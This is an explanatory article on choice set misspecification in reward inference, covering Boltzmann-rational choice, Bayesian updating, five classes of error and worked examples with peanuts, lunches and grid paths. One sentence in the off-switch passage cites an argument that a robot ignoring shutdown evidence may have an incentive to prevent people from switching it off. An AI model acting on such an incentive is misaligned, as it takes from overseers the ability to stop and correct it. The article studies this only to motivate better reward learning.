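# Choice set misspecification in reward inference from human choices

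## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Reward inference is a family of machine learning methods for working out what a person wants from what the person does. A system observes someone driving a route, preferring one answer to another or switching off a machine, then estimates a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Engineers use these methods because writing such a rule by hand is hard, even for a task as ordinary as scrambling an egg. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is from Google Maps. Researchers there fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train a model on people's judgements of which of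 two replies is better.

A choice shows what a person wants only when compared with what they could have chosen instead. Taking the motorway suggests that a driver likes motorways if a quiet coastal road was also open, but suggests little if that road was closed. The choice set is the set of options the person was actually choosing among. The learner, which is the system inferring what the person wants (often a robot), seldom observes this set and has to assume one. Choice set misspecification is the error of assuming the wrong set.

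### The peanut example

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the error with an example. A supermarket stocks an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, plain packet that holds more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot watching assumes that the shopper considered both packets, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

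A made-up example shows how fast this goes wrong. Suppose the shopper is either a peanut lover, who values the flashy packet at 1 and the plain packet at 2, or a packaging lover, who values the flashy packet at 2 and the plain packet at 1. The robot starts by giving each type a probability of 50%. Because people don't always pick their favourite, it assumes that the chance of picking a packet is proportional to exp(2 × value), which is exp(2) = 7.39 for a packet worth 1 and exp(4) = 54.60 for a packet worth 2.

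If both packets were in view, a packaging lover would buy the flashy one with probability 54.60 / (54.60 + 7.39), or 88.1%, and a peanut lover would buy it with probability 11.9%. So when the robot sees the shopper buy the flashy packet, its belief that the shopper is a packaging lover rises from 50% to 88.1%. Each further purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds by another 7.39. After three purchases, the robot is 99.8% sure.

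If the robot uses the true choice set, which holds only the flashy packet, its belief stays at 50% however many purchases it observes, because a packaging lover and a peanut lover would both be certain to pick that packet.

The robot in the first case calculates correctly, but more data only makes it more confident in a conclusion that the data never supported. If the shopper actually loves peanuts and sends the robot to the shop next week, it will pass over the packet the shopper would prefer.

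### Rewards, trajectories and imperfect choosers

Outside the supermarket example, a reward function usually scores a trajectory, which is a whole course of behaviour, such as a path from start to finish. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person performs to show how a task should be done. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a known reward to good behaviour.

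To keep the problem manageable, designers often describe each trajectory by a few features, such as its length or how much dangerous ground it crosses, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The learner doesn't know the weights, which are usually written as theta. The true weights, which capture what the person really wants, are written as theta*.

Next the learner needs a model of how wants turn into choices. The standard one is Boltzmann-rational choice, the general form of the rule in the peanut example:

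P(c | theta, C) = exp(beta × r_theta(c)) / [sum over every c′ in C of exp(beta × r_theta(c′))]

Here C is the choice set, c is the option the person picked, and r_theta(c) is the reward of that option if the weights are theta. The rationality parameter beta sets how reliably the person picks high-reward options. At beta = 0 the person chooses at random, and as beta goes to infinity the person always takes the best option. For values in between, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes the person as acting almost at random when the options are about equally good and almost always taking the best one when it is much better than the rest. A peanut lover who can see both packets buys the plain one 50% of the time at beta = 0, 88.1% of the time at beta = 2 and 99.3% of the time at beta = 5.

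*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall, and the Boltzmann rule is the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. Each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of beta. The peanut lover at beta = 2 gets 1.881 on average where 2 was possible, a shortfall of 0.119. This is a decent justification, but it takes the choice set as given. "The best available" means the best in C, so a peanut lover who has seen only the flashy packet has no shortfall when they buy it.

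Economists call the same rule multinomial logit. They assume that people always choose the option they like best, but that their preferences depend partly on private tastes the researcher can't observe. If those tastes follow an extreme value distribution, the choices look exactly like Boltzmann choices to the researcher. Machine learning researchers derive the formula by treating the randomness as error or as the result of maximising entropy. The two models, which Rawat and Rust compare, differ in interpretation but share the same algebra, so results about the effect of a wrong choice set in one also apply to the other.

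Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences, usually assumes the Boltzmann rule too. A person compares two replies, and the probability that they choose one is a logistic function of the difference between the replies' rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers typically fix beta at a single value for every person and every question, which treats human error as uniform noise when much of it is systematic. The paper proposes using a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias shaped each judgement, and lowering beta for judgements that are more likely to be biased.

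A lower beta would have slowed the robot's mistake in the supermarket but not prevented it. With beta = 0.5, the belief in "packaging lover" still rises to 62.2% after one purchase and 81.8% after three. Only beta = 0 keeps the belief at 50%, and a learner that assumes beta = 0 learns nothing from anyone's choices. Lowering beta treats the purchase as a noisy choice between two packets, when the shopper actually made a good choice with only one packet available.

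### Bayes' rule and the denominator

Given a model of how people choose, the learner can reason backwards from a choice to the wants behind it. It starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate theta before seeing any choices, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(theta | c, C) is proportional to P(c | theta, C) × P(theta)

A candidate theta gains probability if it made the observed choice likely, and loses probability if it made the choice unlikely. With several choices, the learner multiplies their likelihoods, assuming the choices are independent given theta. This is how the robot reached 99.8% after three purchases.

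The choice set enters this calculation only through the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. In the peanut example, the numerator is exp(4) for the packaging lover and exp(2) for the peanut lover, whichever set the robot assumes. If the set contains both packets, the denominator is exp(4) + exp(2) for both types, so it cancels, and the numerators alone raise the robot's belief that the person is a packaging lover to 88.1%. If the set contains only one packet, each type's denominator equals its numerator, so both fractions are 1 and the belief stays at 50%.

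Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe the denominator as a kind of calibration. It measures how good all the options would be under a candidate reward function, so a candidate gets no credit for scoring the chosen option highly if it scores every option highly. Adding 10 to the value of both packets, to represent a shopper who likes snacks in general, leaves every probability unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(20). The inference depends on how far the chosen option stands out from the rest of the set, which a learner will misjudge if it is wrong about what else is in the set.

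Shah and colleagues show the same effect with a robot in two simulated rooms. Alice has been living in the first room, which has a vase in the middle. The robot arrives later and sees only that the vase is intact. Most of the ways Alice could have moved around would have broken the vase, so the robot infers that she cares about vases and walks around this one, even though nobody told it to. In the second room, the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore gives broken vases a weight of nearly zero, and it breaks the vase because its own route goes that way.

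That second result holds only when the robot knows where Alice started. If it treats every starting point as equally likely, its calculation again includes routes that would have smashed the vase. The evidence is still one unbroken vase, but the robot now assumes something different about what Alice might have done.

The denominator is also the hard part to compute. For a demonstration, the natural choice set is every possible behaviour, which may be infinite. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that the standard formula is hard to use directly when the set is very large and the reward is not a simple weighted sum. Researchers therefore use approximations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for instance, replace an intractable sum with one over a finite random sample of options. So even a designer with the right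 choice set in mind may compute with an approximation of it.

### Reward-rational implicit choice

Besides performing a task from start to finish, people reveal what they want by comparing options, interrupting, writing instructions, and leaving furniture where they like it. Until 2020, each of these behaviors had its own methods. Jeon and colleagues then proposed that a learner can treat nearly all of them as approximately rational choices from a set of options that often goes unstated. They called this idea reward-rational implicit choice.

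To apply it, a designer has to supply the choice set and a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. Grounding is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and much human feedback isn't a trajectory. The instruction "Do not go over the water," for example, has no length or lava crossings to score. The learner instead scores each option by the average reward of the trajectories it maps to, and uses that score in the Boltzmann formula in place of r_theta(c).

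The off switch shows how the recipe works. Suppose a person switches off a robot that is halfway across a room. Taken literally, the press means that the robot should stop. But the person could also have done nothing, so the choice set is {press, do nothing}. Pressing stands for the trajectory in which the robot goes halfway and then stays put for the remaining time, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. By pressing, the person in effect ranks the first trajectory above the second, and the robot can learn that something on the path ahead was bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) had already argued that robots should treat a press as evidence about what people want, because a robot that ignores this evidence is likely to have an incentive either to prevent people from switching it off or to switch itself off.

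A reward function that an engineer writes by hand can be feedback too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a proxy reward and treat it as the engineer's choice from all the reward functions she might have written. Each of these stands for the behaviour it would produce in the environment she had in mind. In their example, the engineer is thinking of a landscape of grass and dirt paths with no lava, and her proxy leaves lava out. A proxy that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in that landscape, so her choice between the two is no evidence about how she values lava. A robot that reasons this way stays unsure about lava and, if it also plans cautiously, goes around it, whereas a robot that takes the proxy literally drives into it.

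The table gives the choice set and grounding for five kinds of feedback, following Jeon and colleagues.

| Feedback | Options in the choice set | What each option stands for | Does the person see a list of options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself | Yes |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Itself | No |
| Off switch | Press, or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the full planned path | No |
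| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment | No |
| State of the world | Every state that people's past actions could have led to | The past trajectories that end in that state | No |

The same framework covers physical corrections, spoken instructions and a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give, though the choice sets in these cases are harder to specify.

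What a learner can infer from feedback depends on how the options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has a rug in it and a goal on the far side. If a person compares two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the one around it, the learner finds out about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates that same path instead, the learner also finds out that the goal is desirable, because the person could have demonstrated other, unstated paths that never reach it.

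This is easiest to see when beta goes to infinity and the person never errs. The probabilities then drop out and a choice becomes a list of constraints:

r(chosen option) ≥ r(c) for every c in C

The learner rules out every reward function that violates any of these constraints. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each constraint divides the space of possible weights in two, and the learner discards one side. A comparison gives one constraint, while a demonstration gives one for each alternative in the assumed set, though many of these may be redundant.

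*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the constraint form of this framework to measure how much each kind of feedback narrows the set of possible rewards. With a budget of five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the rewards most, since they can eventually rank any trajectory against any other. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in gridworld simulations, where demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

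Demonstrations have this early advantage because the learner assumes the person rejected a long list of alternatives. If some of those alternatives were never available to the person, the constraints they produce have no basis, and in this form of the model the resulting errors are permanent. In the peanut example, with beta at infinity and both packets in the assumed set, one purchase produces the constraint that the flashy packet is worth at least as much as the plain one. The peanut lover's reward function violates this constraint, so its probability drops to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again.

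### Where the assumed set comes from

Jeon and colleagues distinguish explicit choice sets, which the person is shown, from implicit ones, which the learner has to fill in. An implicit set lets the person search through far more options than an experimenter could list. But Jeon and colleagues warn that, because nobody observes the set, "we may get it wrong, potentially resulting in worse reward inference". They add that a robot with a bad enough model of the human could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

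Demonstrations, the oldest and most familiar case, show how much guesswork is involved. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be all possible trajectories. Larian and colleagues break a demonstration into steps and model the person as choosing, at each step, among the actions available there. Brown and colleagues treat a good demonstration as preferable to the trajectories the learner has produced so far, which gives a much smaller set that grows during training. All three approaches have sensible reasons behind them, mostly computational. But they make different assumptions about what the demonstrator turned down, and none of these assumptions comes from asking the demonstrator.

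Explicit choice sets are safer, though perhaps not as safe as they look, because people may not take in every option put in front of them. Both packets of peanuts, for example, were in plain view on the shelf.

The learner also can't rely on the choices to reveal the choice set. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward function and the way the person turns rewards into behaviour from that behaviour alone. The learner has to assume one of the two or infer it from other data. In the supermarket example, three flashy packets in a row could come from a packaging lover who looked at the whole shelf or a peanut lover who never saw the plain packet, and a fourth purchase won't show which.

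The learner assumes that the person chooses from one set, which Freedman and colleagues write as C_R (R for robot), but the person chooses from another, C_H. C_R is a guess about the human's options and is unrelated to what the robot itself can do. In the supermarket example, C_H holds one packet and C_R holds two. This is one of the five classes of mismatch they distinguish.

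## What a wrong choice set is, and five ways it can be wrong

Freedman and colleagues define choice set misspecification as any difference between C_H, the set of options the person chooses from, and C_R, the set the learner assumes. The person picks an option, c_H, with probability P(c | theta*, C_H), but the learner updates its belief about theta using P(c_H | theta, C_R). Everything else in the learner's model can be right, including the rationality parameter, the grounding function and the list of candidate rewards.

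C_R describes the person's options, not the robot's. A robot arm may be able to carry a cup along millions of paths, but C_R should include only the ones the person could have shown it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, report that work on learning from demonstrations often assumes people can demonstrate any motion the robot's mechanics allow. Under that assumption, a surgeon and someone with a hand tremor have the same choice set.

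### Why options go missing

The peanut shopper didn't notice an option. Economists have long worried about people who miss options this way, and about people who don't bother to look for them. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) gives the example of travellers who search for hotels on one or two booking sites that don't list every hotel. A family choosing a private school may visit a few campuses and never consider the rest.

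Sometimes a person knows about an option but can't carry it out. Jonnavittula and Losey describe someone using a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Keeping the cup level means coordinating many joints at once. An expert can do this, but this user can only keep the cup from tipping over completely. The level path is therefore outside the user's choice set, even though it is the one they want.

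A third cause is that the person never thinks of the option. Freedman and colleagues imagine asking someone to demonstrate a route on a map that has a square marked "goal". People tend to take "goal" to mean the end, so they think only of routes that finish there. The robot treats the goal as just one feature of the map, so it also counts routes that never reach the goal as options.

People can also wrongly believe that an option is unavailable. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people walking to a place to eat without necessarily knowing which places are open. If someone doesn't believe that the noodle shop is open, how much they like noodles doesn't affect where they walk, so their route is no evidence of how much they like them. Conversely, someone who thinks a closed shop is open may set off towards it, so a false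 belief can also add an option to C_H that the world doesn't offer.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) distinguishes the feasible set, every alternative available to a person, from the choice set, the subset they actually choose from. Stock records could show whether the plain peanuts were on the shelf that day, but no record shows whether the shopper saw them. According to the paper, the most common approach is to assume, often without saying so, that everyone chooses from the whole feasible set or a known part of it.

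### Borders with other modelling errors

A learner can also go wrong by assuming the wrong noise level, misreading what an option stands for, leaving out something the person cares about, or assuming that the person understands how the world works. These errors are different in principle from a wrong choice set, but each can be hard to tell apart from one in some cases.

**Noise.** A wrong beta changes how much weight the learner gives a choice, while a wrong choice set changes what the learner compares the choice with. The two errors are hard to separate when a person's attention varies. Suppose a peanut lover always buys the best packet they notice, and notices the plain one on 60% of visits. They buy it 60% of the time. If the packets are worth 1 and 2 as before, so does a peanut lover who always sees both but chooses with a beta of about 0.41. The learner can't tell these two shoppers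 apart, however many visits to the same shelf it observes. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, notes that several economic models of limited attention are formally random utility models, in which people consider everything and their tastes vary at random. The shoppers' behavior differs only if the products change. If the plain packet were better than the flashy one by 10 instead of 1, the noisy shopper would buy it 98% of the time and the inattentive one would still buy it 60% of the time.

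**Grounding.** A grounding function assigns a meaning to each option in the choice set. A learner can have the right options and misread one, for example by taking a press of the off switch to mean "go back to the start" when it means "stop here". A wrong grounding is harder to separate from a wrong choice set when a person pushes a moving robot arm. Jeon and colleagues model such a push as either a correction or an improvement. In a correction, the person chooses among all the pushes they could have given, and each push stands for the planned path bent smoothly through a new point. In an improvement, the person chooses between just the planned path and the new one. A gentle push implies that the person didn't want a harder push if it is a correction, but only that the new path is better than the old one if it is an improvement. Suppose the person wanted the arm further from a vase and gave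 no thought to how much further. A learner that treats the push as a correction then has both the wrong choice set and the wrong grounding, and it can't fix them separately because the grounding depends on which options are in the set.

**Missing rewards.** *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) studies robots whose candidate reward functions all leave out something the person cares about. Bayesian updating only compares the candidates with one another, so the robot can become sure of one when none of them is right. In the paper's method, the robot checks how well any candidate explains what the person did, and learns less when the fit is poor. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists several later methods that flag input the robot can't explain.

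But you can't tell from a poor fit what caused it. Suppose someone steers a robot arm on a long detour while it holds a cup of coffee. They may be keeping the coffee away from a laptop, which the robot has no feature for. Or they may have been unable to steer the direct path with the joystick. Either way, the robot sees a path that none of its candidate rewards would favour over the direct one. Freedman and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their experiments by including theta* among the candidates.

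**False beliefs.** Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people who choose sensibly but are mistaken about what their actions do, such as a driver who brakes hard on an icy road and skids. The driver could have braked gently, but misjudged what braking hard would do. Reddy and colleagues estimate people's beliefs from tasks where the reward is already known. They tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and found that the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. Several sets of beliefs tend to explain the same actions equally well, however, and learning beliefs without knowing the rewards is usually too difficult in practice.

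The same false belief can be a choice set error with one kind of feedback but not with another. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes two people who want the same thing from a robot, but only one of them believes that it can move through walls. Both compare the same pairs of short pieces of trajectory, so their choice sets are identical, and the belief affects only how promising each piece looks. A learning rule that accounts for this effect recovers the same reward function from both people's choices. If they had to demonstrate a whole route instead, their choice sets would differ, because the person who doesn't believe the robot can move through walls would never consider a route through one.

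### Why unavailable options look disliked

The hardest distinction is between an option the person couldn't take and one they didn't want. If an option d is in C_R but not in C_H, it adds a term to the denominator of the Boltzmann formula:

exp(beta × r(d))

When r(d) is very low, d's term in the denominator is almost zero, so including d barely changes the denominator. So whatever someone chooses from a small set, some assignment of rewards to a larger set predicts almost exactly the same choices. For example, a shopper who sees only the flashy packet always buys it. A shopper who sees both packets would also almost always buy the flashy one if they valued it at 1 and the plain one at −10. With a beta of 2, they would buy the plain one about once in 3.6 billion visits.

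Allen makes the match exact by letting utility equal minus infinity, which can mean that an option is unavailable, that the person didn't consider it, or that they find it arbitrarily bad. Allen also proves that a model with finite utilities, in which everyone considers every option, can fit the choices just as well if the observable differences between options (in price, for example) are bounded.

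Bhattacharya and Martin give a simple proof for people who never err. They map the utilities of the options a person considers into the range from 0 to 1, keeping them in the same order, and give every other option a utility between −2 and −1. If the person now chooses from all the options, none that they originally ignored can be chosen, and the order of the rest hasn't changed, so they make the same choice as before. This holds at every price and income, provided that the set of options they consider doesn't change.

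A robot usually has less freedom than this. Its reward function is a weighted sum of a few features, so it can't lower the reward of one missing option without affecting other options. It has to find weights that make the plain packet of peanuts unattractive, and those weights apply to every other product in the shop. The robot therefore infers that the person likes flashy packaging in general, when the person had only overlooked the plain packet.

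#### When the difference matters

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether an option was missing or disliked. The United States ended purchase credits for clean vehicles acquired after 30 September 2025. Sales data don't show which cars each buyer considered. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that an economist doesn't need to know this to work out how much money would compensate buyers for the higher prices, so long as their shortlists stay the same when prices rise. If buyers filter out anything above a certain price, their shortlists shrink and the result no longer holds. Two populations can then respond to prices in exactly the same way and suffer very different losses.

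A household robot is in a worse position than the economist. To decide which packet of peanuts to buy, it needs to know how much the shopper would gain from being offered the plain one, which they may never have considered. Allen calls a change that makes people consider an option an attention intervention, and shows that the two models lead to very different conclusions about the gain. If the shopper had considered everything, the gain is zero, because they had already compared the plain packet with the flashy one. If they hadn't, the gain could be any amount from zero upwards, and their past choices do nothing to narrow the range.

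Roboticists face the same ambiguity when they decide whether to treat something as forbidden or as penalized. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the learner already has a reward function, and instead infers which states and actions are off limits to the person.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why it matters whether a learner infers a constraint or a penalty. The shortest path to a destination goes through a certain spot and earns a reward of 10. The second-shortest path avoids the spot and earns 9. An expert always takes the second-shortest path. A learner could fully explain this either by assuming that the spot is off limits or by giving it a penalty of, say, 1.5, which cuts the reward of the shortest path to 8.5. Now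 suppose that the second-shortest path earns only 8 in a new environment. A learner that treats the spot as off limits still avoids it, but one that uses the penalty goes through it, because 8.5 is more than 8. That would be a mistake if the spot were an open stairwell. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns more generally that, although a learner can fold constraints into a modified reward function, that function may not carry over to an environment with different dynamics or constraints.

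It is no better to assume that everything the expert didn't do was forbidden. As Liu and colleagues point out, that assumption can always explain the expert's behaviour. But the expert's choice would then reveal nothing about their preferences, because they had no alternative. Researchers who infer constraints therefore look for a small set of prohibitions that is enough to explain the behaviour.

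What people want affects what they consider. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that the same hidden traits can shape a person's preferences and determine which items they notice or can get. Someone who dislikes fish may never read the fish page of a menu, so the fish dishes are outside their choice set. A learner that wrongly assumes they read the whole menu will still correctly conclude that they dislike fish. Treating missing options as disliked is therefore sometimes right, but a learner can't tell when from the choices alone.

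### The five classes

Freedman and colleagues classify choice set errors with a number and a letter. The number is 1 if C_R is a subset of C_H, 2 if it is a superset, and 3 if the sets overlap but neither contains the other. The letter depends on c*, the option with the highest true reward in either set. It is A if c* is in both sets, and B if c* is only in C_R, which means the person couldn't choose it.

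Suppose Dana eats lunch in a canteen. She prefers curry to soup and soup to salad, and always takes the best dish she can. An app that recommends lunches sees what she takes and makes an assumption about what was on offer.

| Class | Open to Dana (C_H) | Assumed by the app (C_R) | Dana takes | How this could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Curry, soup, salad | Curry, soup | Curry | The salad bar is new and the app's menu is old |
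| A2 | Curry, soup | Curry, soup, salad | Curry | The salad has run out |
| A3 | Curry, soup | Curry, salad | Curry | The kitchen made soup instead of salad |
| B2 | Soup, salad | Curry, soup, salad | Soup | The curry has run out |
| B3 | Soup, salad | Curry, soup | Soup | The kitchen made salad instead of curry |

There is no class B1. It would need an option that is in C_R but not in C_H, which is impossible when C_R is a subset of C_H.

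The class of error depends on what the person wants as well as on the two choice sets. In the supermarket example, if the shopper loves peanuts, c* is the plain packet and the error is in class B2. If the shopper loves flashy packaging, the same two sets give class A2, and the robot's conclusion is correct. So a learner can't tell whether its error is in class A2 or B2 without knowing theta*, which is what it is trying to learn.

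Suppose the assumed set is too small, so that C_R is a subset of C_H, but it still contains c_H. If the person doesn't make mistakes, c_H is also the best option in C_R, because the person chose the best option in C_H and every option in C_R is also in C_H. In the A1 example, the app correctly infers that Dana likes curry at least as much as soup, but misses that she also passed up the salad.

### The cases left out

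Freedman and colleagues consider only errors where the person's choice, c_H, is in the learner's choice set, C_R. If c_H is outside C_R, the learner can detect that its choice set is wrong. They argue that it should then fall back on some safe policy. For the same reason, they leave out cases where the best option, c*, is available only to the person. A person who never errs would choose c*, and the learner would detect the problem. The simulated human in their experiments always chooses the best option available.

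Real people don't always choose the best option, and the Boltzmann rule that the learner uses allows for this. Suppose that curry, soup and salad are worth 3, 2 and 1 to Dana, and that all three are on offer but the app's choice set omits the curry. If her beta is 2, she takes the curry 87% of the time, which soon exposes the error. If her beta is 0.5, she takes it 51% of the time, and in about 3% of five-day weeks she never takes it, so her choices still usually expose the error within a week. Demonstrations can be much less reliable for this, because their choice sets can be enormous. If a person has 1,000 routes that are almost equally good, and C_R is missing only the best one, they will demonstrate that route about once in every 1,000 attempts.

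An unnoticed error isn't always harmful. Under the Boltzmann rule, adding or removing curry doesn't change how likely Dana is to take soup relative to salad. With a beta of 2, she takes soup on 88.1% of the days when she takes one of those two, which is what the app would predict if they were the only dishes on offer.

The trouble comes when the sets only partly overlap. Suppose the canteen has curry and salad, the app assumes soup and salad, and Dana absent-mindedly takes the salad. The app concludes that she probably prefers salad to soup, but she actually prefers soup. With a beta of 0.5, she would take the salad at 27% of such lunches. As in the B3 example, the dish she takes is the worst one in C_R. But the best dish was available to her, so the error fits none of the five classes. Mistakes also undermine the reassuring result about small sets, since Dana might take soup even when curry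 is available.

Designers can also disable the warning that c_H is outside C_R. In their theoretical analysis, Jonnavittula and Losey assume that c_H is always in C_R, because the robot sees the demonstration before learning from it and can add it to the set. This is hard to avoid in practice. If a designer represents all possible motions by a finite sample, a real demonstration will almost never match one exactly, and a robot that retreated to a safe policy after every mismatch would learn very little.

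But adding the option also discards the evidence that the set was wrong. Suppose the canteen has soup and salad, but the app's menu lists only curry. When Dana takes soup, the app could infer that its menu is out of date. If it just adds soup to the menu, it now assumes that she chose soup over curry. The mistake was obvious before, but now it is hidden and falls in class B3, the class that did the most damage in Freedman and colleagues' experiments.

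## How missing and extra options change the inferred reward

A wrong choice set can distort the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If the learner includes an option the person never had, it treats that option as one the person rejected. If it leaves out an option the person did have, it loses the evidence that the person rejected it.

### Extra options count as rejections

Suppose a set of options S sits inside a larger set B, and the chosen option c is in both. Under the Boltzmann rule,

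P(c | theta, B) = P(c | theta, S) × P(choice falls in S | theta, B)

The proof is short. Write Z_S for the sum of exp(beta × r_theta(c′)) over every option c′ in S, and Z_B for the same sum over B. Then

exp(beta × r_theta(c)) / Z_B = [exp(beta × r_theta(c)) / Z_S] × [Z_S / Z_B]

and Z_S / Z_B is the probability that someone choosing from B takes something in S. This property is the Luce Choice Axiom, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* states as a condition on how often people choose each item from menus of different sizes.

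In the peanut example, S contains only the flashy packet and B contains both packets. The first factor is 1 for both types of shopper, so the robot's inference came entirely from the second factor, which is the probability that each type of shopper would leave the plain packet on the shelf.

A learner that assumes B when the truth is S therefore multiplies the correct likelihood by a term that shouldn't be there. This term shifts probability from candidate rewards that make the extra options attractive to those that make them unattractive. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, derive the same term for the economists' version of the formula and note that the distortion is likely to be larger when the person would have liked the extra options more.

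When C_R and C_H only partly overlap, applying the identity to each of them gives

learner's likelihood / correct likelihood = P(choice falls in C_H | theta, C_R) / P(choice falls in C_R | theta, C_H)

The numerator of this fraction is the false evidence from options the person didn't have, and the denominator is the real evidence the learner misses because it doesn't know about some of the options the person turned down. The denominator equals 1 if C_R only adds options, and the numerator equals 1 if C_R only leaves options out. In class A3 and B3 errors, C_R does both.

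### The learner compares the choice with an average

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, there is a simple formula for the direction in which a choice pushes the weights. Let f(c) be the list of features of option c. Then

gradient of log P(c | theta, C_R) = beta × [f(c) − average of f over C_R]

The average counts each option in proportion to the probability the learner currently gives it. Raising the weight on a feature makes the chosen option look better, but it does the same for every other option with that feature, and only the difference affects the likelihood. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses this gradient to learn from demonstrated paths. The weight on lava goes down if a demonstration crosses less lava than the learner expects, and up if it crosses more.

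So the same demonstration can push a weight either way, depending on what the learner compares it with. In Jonnavittula and Losey's example of the joystick user and the cup of coffee, the robot considers two opposite rewards, one for keeping the coffee in the cup and one for spilling it. The best this user can do is spill 75% of the coffee, but the robot assumes the user could have spilled any amount from none to all. Because 75% is more than most of those alternatives, the robot concludes, for any beta above zero, that the user wants to spill coffee.

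If the robot assumes that the options are evenly spread between spilling 0% and 100% of the coffee, the average option spills 50%. If the reward is plus or minus the fraction spilled, one demonstration that spills 75% multiplies the odds in favour of "wants to spill" by exp(beta / 2). With a beta of 4, the robot's belief that the user wants to spill rises from 50% to 88%. If the robot knew that the user could only spill between 75% and 100%, the average option would spill 87.5%, and the same demonstration would give a 73% belief that the user wants to keep the coffee in the cup.

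Designers can change this average without meaning to. Ziebart and colleagues recorded about 13,000 taxi trips around Pittsburgh, on a map with over 300,000 road segments, and fitted their model to some of them. They assumed that drivers chose from a class of "reasonably good paths" rather than from every path up to some length, mainly because this made the computation faster and limited how often the paths went round in circles. It also meant that the model didn't treat each driver as having rejected a huge number of pointless loops. If it had, almost any sensible route would have counted as strong evidence that the driver disliked long drives.

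### An example with five paths

This made-up example uses both formulas. A robot watches a person choose a path across a grid. Each path has two features, the number of lava squares it crosses and the number of time steps it takes. The robot knows that the weight on each feature is either +1 or −1, and it gives each of the four combinations a prior probability of 25%. Beta is 1. The person dislikes both lava and delay, so both true weights are −1.

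| Path | Lava | Time | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 4 | −7 |
| q | 5 | 4 | −9 |
| u | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| v | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| w | 2 | 3 | −5 |

The person can choose only p or q, and picks p. The next table shows what the robot infers from this choice if it assumes the right set, and if it makes a class B2 or B3 error. The column headings give the sign for lava first, so (−,+) means the person dislikes lava and likes taking a long time. The column "p minus average" compares p with the plain average of the assumed set, which is the comparison a learner makes if it starts with both weights at zero.

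| Assumed set | p minus average (lava, time) | (−,−), the truth | (−,+) | (+,−) | (+,+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q}, correct | −1, 0 | 44% | 44% | 6% | 6% |
| {p, q, u}, class B2 | −0.67, +0.67 | 11% | 73% | 6% | 11% |
| {p, v, w}, class B3 | +1, +1 | 1% | 22% | 22% | 56% |

With the correct set, the robot learns that the person dislikes lava, because p crosses two fewer lava squares than q. It learns nothing about time, because both paths take four steps. The robot therefore splits nearly all its belief between the two combinations with a negative weight on lava.

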